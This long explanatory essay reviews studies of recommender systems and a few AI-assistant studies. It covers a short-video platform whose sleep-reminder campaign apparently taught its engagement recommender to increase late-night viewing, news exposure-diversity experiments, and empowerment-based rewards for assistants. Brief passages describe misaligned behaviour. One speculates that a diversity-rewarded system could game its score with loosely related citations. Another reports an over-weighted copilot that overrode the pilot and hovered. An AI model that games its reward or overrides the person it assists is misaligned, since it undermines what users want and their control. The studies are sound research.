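Google deliberately built exploration into its recommenders, but a recommender can also learn from unusual videos that people see for some other reason. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign urging people to stop watching and go to sleep. The people it targeted watched more late at night, and still did two months later. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) argue that the recommender accidentally learned from the campaign how to keep people watching.

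The campaign is relevant because it showed people something the recommender would usually have left out, and a system built to maximize engagement then learned from their responses. It was not designed to broaden anyone's taste.

### One video between 1 and 5 a.m.

The platform has more than 400 million daily users, and the average user gets about 400 videos a day. The recommender scores each video on predicted viewing time, likes, shares and similar signals, weighted to suit the company's business goals, and shows those with the highest scores. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time for bed.

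From April 29 to May 6, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 percent of users. Suppose a video needs a score of 0.70 to appear and a reminder scores 0.65. A boost of 0.10 raises the reminder's score to 0.75, so it appears in place of another video. The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared, so it put at most one extra reminder among the roughly 3,200 videos that an average user would get over the eight days.

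Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the campaign group with 100,000 others. Reminder videos reached 18.48 percent of the campaign group and 2.26 percent of the comparison group, where the videos got no boost. During the campaign, the campaign group used the app 2.18 percent more than the comparison group overall, and 14.75 percent more between 1 and 5 a.m.

These averages include the large majority who never got a reminder. If the campaign affected people only through the reminders, late-night use rose by about 93 percent among those who got a reminder because of the boost. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short video, especially since exploration often lowers engagement at first.

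Two checks make the result more credible. About a third of the people in the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, so the boost couldn't reach them. Among these people, the two groups used the app about equally. The campaign also had no detectable effect on live streams, which are outside the video recommender.

The table shows how much higher use was in the campaign group. The figures for the campaign itself differ slightly from those above because they come from weekly instead of daily data.

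| Period | Late-night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week after | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks after | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks after | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks after | +3.6% | no significant difference |

The lasting increase in late-night use is well supported. The evidence for overall use is weaker, because the estimates for the first six weeks only just reach significance, three of them at the looser threshold of p < 0.1.

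The reminders may have worked as intended on a few people. Among those who hadn't used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2 percent lower in the campaign group, though this difference was barely significant.

### How a sleep reminder could train a recommender

Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. A viewer might enjoy celebrity videos but rarely see them, so the recommender collects little evidence that she wants more and continues to show her few. When the campaign puts one in her feed, she watches it to the end. This reveals a latent interest, and the retrained recommender shows her more celebrity videos and others like them. It continues to do so after the boost ends because its estimate of her taste has changed.

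The researchers' model explains why ordinary viewing doesn't correct the mistake. In the model, m is the recommender's estimate of how much of her feed should be celebrity videos, and θ is the share that would suit her best. On average, new behavior moves the estimate to

$$m_{\text{new}} = (1-\omega)\,m + \omega\,\theta$$

where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the behavior is more informative. Changing recommendations has a cost, so the system acts only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

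Suppose celebrity videos make up 2 percent of her feed, 10 percent would suit her best, and the threshold is 1 percentage point. In an ordinary week, ω is 0.05, so the estimate rises by 0.4 points, which is below the threshold, and her feed stays the same. The campaign raises ω to 0.25. The estimate then rises by 2 points, and celebrity videos go from 2 to 4 percent of her feed.

The researchers assume the threshold and don't claim to have observed one on the platform. In the model, the campaign raises the share of celebrity videos for a whole period, whereas the real boost supplied a single video, which can't improve a week of viewing much by itself. So if forced exploration explains the rise in use during the campaign, the recommender must have started adapting within days.

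### Changes in the feed

The main evidence for retraining is that the campaign group's recommendations changed in many categories. The table gives the relative change in some categories' share of the feed, compared with the other group.

| Category | During the campaign | Next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime and comics | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +1.46% | +0.58% |
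| Current affairs and news | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | −2.42% | −2.41% |

Categories tended to gain more if, before the campaign, they had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity entertainment. Luo and colleagues interpret this as the recommender updating its estimates of what people like and applying them to related subjects.

The details fit this interpretation less well. Games gained far more than celebrity entertainment, the category the reminders had supposedly revealed a taste for. The shifts in games and books were also as large in the eight weeks after the campaign as during it, while the effect on late-night use fell by more than half.

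The groups' feeds may already have differed slightly. The researchers checked that the groups matched in demographics and app use, but they don't report checking the categories in people's feeds. They found no systematic shift in the first video of each session on the first day, which is somewhat reassuring, but those videos were only a small part of what people saw.

The mix may also have changed because people were watching at different hours. The recommender uses the time of day, so if it shows more games and less news at 2 a.m., anyone who stays up later will get more games, even if the system has learned nothing new about them. Comparing only the videos people were shown during the day would help test this.

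### Differences by earlier exposure

If the recommender was correcting a mistake, the effect should be largest where the mistake was largest. Luo and colleagues split people into five groups by how much celebrity content they had been getting. During the campaign, celebrity content's share of the feed hardly changed for the group that had been getting the most. It rose by 1.13 percent in the next group, 1.71 percent in the middle group, and 0.62 percent in each of the two groups that had been getting the least.

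The researchers expected this pattern. They argue that the system already had information about the tastes of people at both ends and lacked the most information about those in the middle. But none of the differences between groups was statistically significant, and the largest increase was about one extra celebrity video every nine days.

The argument about people at the low end is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. Forced exploration is supposed to help because the recommender has little data on categories it rarely shows. The people who got the fewest celebrity videos should therefore include many whose tastes it had predicted wrongly.

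### Other explanations

Luo and colleagues argue that persuasion or novelty would have produced a short-lived effect centered on the reminders. They take more seriously the possibility that the reminders worked as advertisements, making people want more celebrity content. To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of those that people play}$$

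The share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, and the rise had no significant link to how closely the category was related to celebrities. If the reminders had worked as advertisements, the rise should have been larger in categories related to celebrities.

This is evidence against the advertising explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. If a reminder made someone want more celebrity videos, she would watch more of them and the recommender would then supply more. As in the woodworking example, a newly created taste and a latent interest could leave much the same record.

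Habit is another serious rival explanation. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) paid American adults to cut their social media use for three weeks. Six weeks after the payments ended, participants still used it 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. A week of late nights on a video app could likewise become a habit. Luo and colleagues object that a habit would repeat people's existing viewing without changing its mix, but the mix could change if people watch different things at night. Live streaming did not increase, which is better evidence against a general habit of staying up with the app.

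Habit and retraining are hard to separate in either experiment. Many of the apps that Allcott and colleagues studied also adapt to what people do, so the recommendations may have changed when people used the apps less.

The two groups in the sleep experiment could also have influenced each other, because the same recommender learned from both. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) found signs of this kind of influence in a large live test of a global recommender. If the campaign led the recommender to show more celebrity videos to everyone, comparing the groups would understate the campaign's effect. Luo and colleagues expect any such influence to be limited because only a tenth of users were in the campaign group.

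Random assignment establishes that the campaign put more reminders in people's feeds and increased late-night use for at least eight weeks. It's still unclear whether the recommender had been supplying too few celebrity videos, whether people already wanted them, or whether retraining caused the increase. Forced exploration could plausibly explain why the increase lasted, but the evidence for it is indirect. The platform could test this by showing reminders to two random groups and leaving one group's responses out of the training data. If late-night use stayed high only in the group whose responses were included, retraining would be the likely cause.

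### Exploration data and engagement

The recommender trained on how people responded to the reminders, and its objective was engagement. If Luo and colleagues are right, the platform's reason for showing the reminders made no difference to what the recommender learned from them. The same could happen with a program meant to broaden people's tastes.

Suppose a service shows someone ten unfamiliar topics for a week. She is glad to discover pottery but spends the most time on celebrity gossip. A ranking system trained on watch time may then fill her feed with gossip, offering her less variety than she had before that week. Luo and colleagues did not measure how varied each person's viewing was, so their experiment doesn't show whether this happened to anyone.

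A designer could keep such data out of the engagement model, but would then lose the improvement that Su and colleagues got from training on exploration data. The designer could instead let the recommender learn from the data and keep measuring what people see for months after the program ends. A test that stopped on the last day of the sleep campaign would have missed the lasting effect.

Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately run campaigns like this to find demand their recommenders have missed. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the campaign's original purpose, since what a platform learns this way can increase the use it says it wants to reduce.

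### Whether people were better off

The researchers' more favorable reading is that the recommender's estimates of what people liked had been wrong, and the campaign improved the match between people and videos by helping to correct them. A small increase in the share of videos that people played supports this reading. In the eight weeks after the campaign, people played about 274 of every 1,000 celebrity videos they got, compared with 272 in the other group.

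But a video that someone plays is not necessarily one she is glad to have watched. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a viewer with an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each video, there is a probability q that her thoughtful side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the video tempts her impulsive side into playing another one, whatever her thoughtful side wants. If she visits at all, the expected number of videos T and her expected benefit S are

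$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

where v is the value of a video she wants and W is the value of what she could be doing instead.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.9 and p is 0.5. She watches 11 videos and gets a benefit of 9. The platform then changes its recommendations, and she watches 16. If the new videos hold her thoughtful interest for longer (q = 0.933), her benefit rises to 14. If they are only harder to stop watching (p = 0.857), it falls to 4. The platform records 16 videos in both cases. She may also keep coming back in both, since the benefit is still positive, so eight weeks of higher use doesn't show whether her benefit rose or fell.

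At 2 a.m. the alternative is usually sleep, so W may be high, and she may not feel the lack of sleep until morning. The platform considered late-night use unhealthy enough to campaign against it. Some of the additional viewing was therefore probably unwanted, but it's hard to say how much. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems accounted for 31 percent of social media use among participants in their 2020 experiment. They also stress that people can use something more than they would like and still benefit from it overall.

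Experiments with weaker personalization suggest that a close match can have both effects at once. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users for an ordinary week, then a week with a less personalized feed. In the second week, they used TikTok less and controlled their use better, but enjoyed it less. In a two-week experiment with 612 people, Masciantonio and Gugushvili (*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, 2025) found that turning off personalization reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports that users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, who had turned off personalization for four weeks used the app less afterward and said they worked or studied more efficiently.

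Removing personalization is a much bigger change than adding one video, so we can't infer from these results how the sleep campaign affected people. Luo and colleagues leave that question open and recommend that future experiments include surveys or measures of well-being. Asking both groups how they had slept and whether they had meant to stay up would have helped.

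## Broader exposure to news and political views

A recommender that shows someone only science fiction may keep her from finding other things she would enjoy. If a news recommender shows her only one side of a political argument, it may also harm other people, because she votes. Researchers who study news therefore often want recommenders to show a wider range of views for the public's sake, whether or not the reader wants it.

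The usual term for this is exposure diversity. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2017), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, take the concept from media policy, which holds that citizens in a democracy should draw on a mix of sources with different viewpoints so that they can make balanced and well-considered decisions. Many people feared that recommenders would create filter bubbles, in which readers get only the subjects and perspectives they already favor. Helberger and colleagues asked whether designers could build recommenders that broaden what readers see.

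### Four ideas of democracy

People who agree that news should be varied can still disagree about what kind of variety matters. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, connected this question to theories of democracy and described a different type of recommender for each.

Suppose parliament is debating a housing bill, and a reader mostly follows cycling. Under the liberal model, news should support her autonomy and personal development, so a recommender might show her more about cycling and the transport policy behind it. Under the participatory model, news should help her be an active citizen, so the recommender should show her coverage of the housing bill, explained at a level she can follow. The deliberative model is meant to foster reasoned debate, so the recommender would give her calm articles for and against the bill, with equal space for each side. The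 critical model is meant to challenge the status quo, so the recommender might lead with an angry account by a tenant facing eviction.

*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticizes research on news recommenders for drawing mostly on liberal and deliberative theories and neglecting agonism, which treats political conflict as a permanent part of democracy.

The models also differ on whether readers should all see the same news. The liberal model allows readers' news to differ, while the participatory and deliberative models call for a common set of stories. As with music and films, variety for each person can rise while variety across people falls, or the reverse. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) describes earlier work in which giving everyone the same varied set of articles maximized variety for each reader and minimized variety across readers.

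### Measuring news against a reference

*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures based on these models. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, revised them so that they all use the same formula. Each measure compares the recommendations with a reference, such as all the articles available that day. If P is the distribution of some feature in the reference and Q is its distribution in the recommendations, the divergence between them is

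$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)}$$

where H is Shannon entropy. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

Since people mostly look at the top of a list, the article in place r gets a weight of 1/r. Suppose half of the available articles mention party A and half mention party B, and the recommender lists two articles about A followed by two about B. By a simple count, the list matches the available articles perfectly. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, however, party A's weighted share of the list is 72 percent, and the divergence is 0.19. A list with only party A would have a divergence of 0.56.

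The table shows what each measure compares and what the result should be under each model of democracy. A dash means that no particular result is required.

| Measure | Comparison | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic calibration | Recommended topics with topics the reader has read about | Low | High | – | – |
| Fragmentation | One reader's news stories with another's | High | Low | Low | – |
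| Activation | Emotional intensity of recommended and available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | Political actors in recommended and available articles | – | Same mix | Equal shares | Reversed mix |
| Alternative voices | Minority voices in recommended and available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

If 70 percent of available articles mention the government and 30 percent the opposition, the participatory model calls for a list split 70/30, the deliberative model 50/50, and the critical model 30/70. No single list can satisfy all three, so an editor using RADio has to choose a purpose for the variety first. This is RADio's main advance over average dissimilarity, which gives a list one score regardless of purpose.

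Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the measures on MSN News data, using four neural recommenders, a list of the most popular articles and a random selection. The neural recommenders' selections were closer to readers' past topics, with a divergence of about 0.57 to 0.58, compared with 0.66 for random articles. They were also closer to the available mix of political actors (0.12 to 0.14, compared with 0.26).

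Random selection diverged most on every measure, but the researchers reject the conclusion that it therefore suits the critical model. A random list can differ from the available news in any direction, including toward even more coverage of the powerful, and the measures don't capture the direction. The formula also treats all categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right one.

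The data behind the scores can be cruder than the mathematics. For the alternative voices score, software counted a person named in an article as a minority voice if it couldn't find a Wikipedia page for them. This rule would count a little-known local businessman as a minority voice but exclude a famous civil rights leader.

Engineers can already use the algorithm presented in *D-RDW* (2025) to steer the mix of party mentions and emotional tone in a news list toward a target, but choosing the target is harder. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that past behavior can help a designer estimate accuracy but doesn't show how much diversity is ideal, and that giving readers the amount they usually get wouldn't increase diversity.

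### Five weeks with a Swiss news app

RADio measures what a recommender shows, but readers may ignore an article, open it without understanding it, or understand its argument and reject it. Exposure, reading, understanding and persuasion therefore each need separate evidence.

In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) tested several of these steps. They built an app that combined articles from Swiss outlets across the political spectrum and hid each article's source. For five weeks, one group got articles that matched their own politics, another got articles from the whole spectrum, and a third got the newest articles first.

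The app labeled articles by who read them. A survey placed each user on two scales, left to right and conservative to liberal. An article's position was the average position of the users who had spent more than ten seconds on it, with those who liked it counted three times as much. "Diverse" therefore means popular with people of different politics, which may differ from containing different opinions. In a check of 100 articles, however, the topics and positions mostly fit the labels.

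People shown diverse recommendations read articles further from their own political positions. The average distance was 0.43, compared with 0.35 for people shown the newest articles and 0.21 for people shown articles matching their views. Yet the three groups didn't differ in how broad or impartial they found the news, how much they used the app or how useful they found it. A service could apparently widen its readers' political reading without annoying them, though they also wouldn't notice the change.

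The best-known result concerns tolerance. After the five weeks, users rated their agreement with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views" on a five-point scale. Heitz and colleagues report that diverse recommendations were associated with greater tolerance, especially among conservatives. In their regression, the difference from the newest-first group was

$$\text{difference in tolerance} = 1.44 - 2.57 \times \text{position}$$

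where position runs from 0 for the most conservative users to 1 for the most liberal. The formula gives a difference of +1.44 points at the conservative end and +0.16 in the middle, but −1.13 at the liberal end. If we believe the gain for conservatives, the same equation suggests a loss for strong liberals, which the paper's summary leaves out.

Neither figure deserves much confidence, because the diverse group had only 28 people. The researchers had assigned about 53 to it but surveyed only those who used the app heavily or rated many articles, so the surveyed groups may not be comparable. They also didn't measure tolerance beforehand. The result about reading is more credible because it is based on what people did in the app. Self-rated political knowledge did not differ between the groups, and nobody tested whether people had become better at explaining an opposing argument.

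### Getting people to open the article

Mulder, Inel and Oosterman ran an experiment with more than 2,000 users of Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator, and found that these readers were willing to read recommendations with varied viewpoints. What they read depended significantly on how the site presented the articles.

*Enhancing diversity in news recommendations increases click-through rates* (2026) compared three methods of diversifying a large news service's recommendations in a live test. As the title reports, readers clicked more. The service wanted to uphold editorial values, so in this case diversifying recommendations served both the editors' goal and engagement.

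Personalization can also spread reading across more of a news service. In a live test described in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), the personalized group's clicks were spread more evenly across the service's sections and went to less popular articles. This resembles the collective result for podcasts on Spotify.

Variety across news sections is weak evidence of variety in political views, however. Someone who reads the sports, food and politics pages of one partisan outlet may meet only one political outlook. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalized news service, warns against treating variety of categories or publishers as variety of ideology, and against treating clicks as a full measure of attention.

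How a page presents articles can matter as much as which articles it includes. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) reports an experiment that randomized the order of political articles and the number of likes shown beside them. Articles at the top received 17.8 percent of clicks, and those at the bottom received 7.8 percent. Articles with the highest like counts received 21 percent, and those with the lowest received 7.2 percent. Like counts alone predicted clicks better than an article's political stance did. A service could therefore include an opposing view in every list and still ensure that few people read it. RADio's weights account for an article's position in the list but not for its likes. The experiment may exaggerate both effects, since study participants have less reason to care about the subject than people looking for news.

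### A month of opposing views on Twitter

The strongest warning about exposure diversity comes from a Twitter field experiment reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent accounts on the opposite political side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages.

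Participants answered ten policy questions before and after the experiment, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who didn't (p = 0.008). Democrats who got it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, which was not significant (p = 0.45). These figures imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 0.03 to 0.21 for Republicans and −0.07 to 0.03 for Democrats, with negative numbers meaning more liberal.

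The experiment found a small backfire effect among Republicans and no clear effect among Democrats. The 0.14-point gap between the parties is more than two and a half times its standard error, so it appears not to be due to chance.

The paper also gives much larger estimates for people who followed the instructions. The shift was 0.19 points for Republicans who followed the account throughout, and 0.60 for those who answered every question about its messages correctly. The increase with compliance that Bail and colleagues report largely follows from their method, which attributes the whole group's shift to the people who complied. If 316 Republicans moved by an average of 0.12 points, the total is about 38 points. Dividing that total gives 0.21 each for the 181 who followed the account, or 0.72 each for the 53 who answered everything correctly. The 0.60 estimate makes sense only if the messages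 had no effect on people who followed the account but missed a question. That is hard to believe, so 0.12 is the safer figure.

The cause of the shift is also unclear. The messages came from prominent partisans, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, so Republicans may have been reacting to elites, or to seeing more politics of any kind. Bail and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and warn against assuming that opposing views polarize people in every setting. A Swiss reader who opens an unlabeled article about pensions has a very different experience from a Republican who is paid to read Democratic politicians.

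### Less like-minded content on Facebook

Another way to broaden what people see is to show them less from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tried this during the 2020 US presidential election in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*. In data on all active adult US Facebook users, most of what people saw came from sources that shared their politics, although only a small fraction of it was political information and news.

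The researchers reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 consenting users. These users saw more content from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. But the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes the researchers chose in advance, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

The Facebook and Twitter results are compatible. Bail and colleagues added a daily stream of political messages to people's feeds, while Nyhan and colleagues changed the balance of ordinary feeds in which politics was a minor part. Less exposure to politics could easily have a smaller effect. But the Facebook experiment was far larger and closer to what a platform might do, so it is the better guide to the effects of rebalancing a feed. It gives no reason to expect either a backlash or a reduction in polarization over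 a single election season.

An experiment on individuals can also miss effects on what others write. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. Changing the feeds of 23,377 people would hardly alter the incentives for people who post. If Facebook made the same change for the whole country, politicians and publishers might start writing for a different audience, but an experiment of this size can't test whether they would.

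Attitude change is also an odd test of exposure diversity. A voter might read the best case against a tax she supports, understand it, and still support the tax. On the deliberative model, the recommender has succeeded, although a survey of her opinions would show no effect. If she became more certain because she found the objections weak, the survey might even record a backfire. To distinguish her response from a reflexive hardening, researchers would have to ask people to state the other side's argument. Neither the Twitter nor the Facebook experiment made people's ability to do this a main outcome.

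### AI answers at The Washington Post

A recent experiment found that a news service can both make reading more varied and increase what readers have in common. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed a test that The Washington Post ran on its website from October 1 to November 7, 2024, before launching an AI search feature. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search, 26,639 got the ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 got the same kind of list below an AI answer that summarized and cited up to five articles from the newspaper's archive.

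The researchers used software to divide articles into 58 topics. They called the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary group "shared". They counted each AI answer as one article, with a topic mix that was the average of the articles it cited. They measured concentration with an effective number of topics, which works like the effective number of titles on Netflix but is calculated from entropy.

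| Measure | Ordinary search | AI answers, counting answers and articles | AI answers, counting articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers reached by a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Consumption of shared topics per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Consumption of other topics per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 | 0.76 |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Effective number of topics for the whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
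| Group's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

Consumption of shared topics rose by 69 percent. Diversity also increased, with the number of effective topics rising by 0.86 to 1.08 per reader and by 1.46 to 2.58 for the whole group (95 percent confidence intervals).

These changes are compatible because readers consumed more of everything. Consumption of shared topics grew, but consumption of other topics grew faster, so shared topics fell from about 50 to 46 percent of the total.

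Suppose Ann reads an article about the election and Ben reads one about football. An AI then gives each of them an answer that is half about the topic they had read about and half about the economy. Each has now read about two topics instead of one, and together they have read about three instead of two. They also now have a topic in common, which they didn't before. Unlike the four people who converged on items A and B, Ann and Ben gained this overlap without any topic dropping out.

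### What the answers changed

The answers themselves accounted for 98 percent of the increase in shared consumption. The diversity of the articles each person opened hardly changed, with a difference of 0.03 topics (interval −0.10 to 0.16). As a group, people opened articles on a somewhat wider range of topics, and on less popular ones. Lee and colleagues found no sign that readers were searching for more obscure subjects or that the cited articles were more obscure than the ordinary results.

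The main finding therefore depends on how we count an answer's topics, and the researchers' method favors variety. An answer that cites five articles is assigned the topics of all five, so it will usually cover more topics than one article. To check whether readers simply consumed more, the researchers compared two randomly chosen items per reader. The gap remained (4.67 topics with AI answers, 3.71 without), but this check still averages the cited articles. Other methods of assigning topics also found an increase, but it ranged from 0.3 topics per reader with a second topic model to 4.2 when the software classified the text of the answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

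Counting answers as articles also overstates the amount of information people received. The answers averaged roughly 120 words, about a tenth as long as the articles people opened. Total consumption rose by 82 percent by the researchers' measure, but the number of words shown to readers rose by only 14 percent. The increases in diversity and shared consumption persisted when the researchers counted each answer as half an article, but they didn't test counting it as a tenth.

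The increase in overlap needs a similar adjustment. Lee and colleagues scored how similar each pair of readers' topics were from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.026 with ordinary search to 0.068 with AI answers. A pair scored zero if either reader had consumed nothing that the software could classify. Because AI answers appear without a click, 89 percent of readers who had them consumed something classifiable, compared with 60 percent of those with ordinary search. That difference alone would more than double the average. Among pairs in which both readers had consumed something classifiable, the implied rise is from about 0.070 to 0.086, or roughly a fifth.

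It is also unclear how carefully people read the answers. They spent 58 percent longer on search pages, which suggests that many read at least part of them. They also searched 29 percent more often. A second search may mean that an answer made someone curious or that it failed to help, and the records don't show which. The experiment measured well what people saw and which articles they opened, but it didn't test their understanding or opinions. Two readers who both saw an answer about immigration may have drawn opposite conclusions.

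A smaller concern is how readers were assigned to groups. The newspaper says the assignment didn't depend on who the readers were, but it didn't disclose the code. The proportion who got AI answers also varied from day to day. The groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for these differences changed the results little, so they probably don't explain effects this large.

The results may not apply to services such as Google's AI Overviews, which draw on many publishers. Such a service could cover many topics while relying on a few outlets for most of them.

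The Post's system retrieved articles that seemed relevant to the query and summarized them. Nobody had rewarded it for diversity, and the added variety was a side effect of putting several articles into one answer. If a publisher rewarded a system for the effective number of topics, the system could raise its score by citing five loosely related articles under every answer. The text that people read could stay the same, because the main measure takes an answer's topics from its citations.

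## Assistants rewarded for widening human options

Every reward described so far depends on what a recommender showed or what people consumed. Some AI researchers want to reward assistants for what a person could do, even if the person never does it. They use a quantity called empowerment, from research on robots and simple organisms. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information an agent could send from its actions, through its environment, to its later perceptions.

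### Two doors

The definition treats the world as a communication channel. A person's actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives. If different actions lead to different states, someone who sees only the result can work out what the person did. Mutual information measures how much the result reveals, and empowerment is the channel's capacity, the highest mutual information that any pattern of behavior could produce:

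$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A), \qquad \text{capacity} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

A is the action, S is the later state and H is Shannon entropy. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the later state that remains once we know the action.

Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with two doors that lead to different rooms. The doors always work, so her action determines where she ends up, and the mutual information equals the entropy of her choices. It is 0 bits if she always takes door A, 0.47 bits if she takes door A nine times in ten, and 1 bit if she takes each door half the time. The capacity is 1 bit in all three cases because it depends on what she could do. Klyubin and colleagues insist on disregarding an agent's actual behavior when they measure its empowerment.

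Suppose a hallway has two doors and a woman always uses door A. An assistant scored on mutual information under her actual behavior can raise its score from 0 bits to 1 by coaxing her through door B half the time, but it gets no credit for adding a door she never opens. An assistant scored on capacity gains nothing from changing which door she uses. Adding a third door to a new room would raise its score from 1 bit to 1.58, even if she never opened it.

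Capacity therefore measures the breadth available to people, while mutual information under their actual behavior roughly measures the breadth they consume. When the doors are reliable, this mutual information is the same entropy that Spotify's researchers calculated from people's podcast listening. Researchers have proposed both capacity and mutual information as rewards for assistants, and often call both empowerment.

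### AvE and the hovering copilot

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", wanted an assistant that didn't need to guess what a person was trying to do. They added the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The weight c sets how much empowerment matters. Their formula for empowerment takes the maximum over possible actions, so it is capacity.

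The first test used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The table compares this assistant with ones that guessed the goal from the person's movements, across 100 trials in which the person started boxed in at the center.

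| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps, when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guessed between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Guessed among all spaces on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximized empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal failed when they put a block on top of the true goal, because the person then waited beside it and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant always freed the person but took longer, so it is a good choice only when goals are hard to guess.

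Counting outcomes was too slow for live use with people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a proxy, the variance of the final positions in a few random simulations. Like capacity, the proxy doesn't depend on the person's habits, but it measures how spread out the outcomes are instead of how many there are. It can therefore score two tight clusters at the extremes higher than an even spread, as average pairwise dissimilarity can. Random buffeting can also raise the variance without giving the person more control, and the researchers acknowledge that the proxy assumes about the same amount of noise everywhere.

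They tested the proxy on 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a difficult spacecraft-landing game, with a copilot program that could override their controls. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. Both copilots earned a reward for landing at the target, which neither could see, and one also earned the empowerment bonus. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the copilot that earned the bonus and 17 percent with the other (p < 0.0001), mostly because the bonus led the copilot to keep the craft steady.

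The evidence that people felt more in control is weaker. They rated their sense of control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that they gave up some control of the side thrusters in exchange for stability.

When the researchers set c too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A craft can go to many places while it is in the air but not once it has landed, so a reward for keeping options open can discourage using any of them. The successful version avoided this because the bonus was small and landing still earned a reward. The study is good evidence for adding a small empowerment bonus to a task reward, but not for replacing the task reward.

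### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use the other quantity. They call it effective empowerment and define it as

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, I(a_t;\, s^{+} \mid s_t)\right]$$

where a is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, and γ makes later moments count for less. They calculate the mutual information under the actual behavior of the person and the assistant, and say explicitly that earlier work used the highest value possible.

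One reason for the change is that an assistant can observe only what people actually do. The other is that people don't care about most of the states they could reach, so an assistant should help with the ones their behavior leads to.

To estimate the quantity, the assistant learns successor features, which are lists of numbers that encode where a situation is likely to lead. One list, φ, takes account of the person's current action, and another, φ′, leaves it out. A third, ψ, describes a future state. Apart from a constant, the reward is

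$$(\phi - \phi')\cdot\psi \approx \log \frac{P(s^{+} \mid s, a)}{P(s^{+} \mid s)}$$

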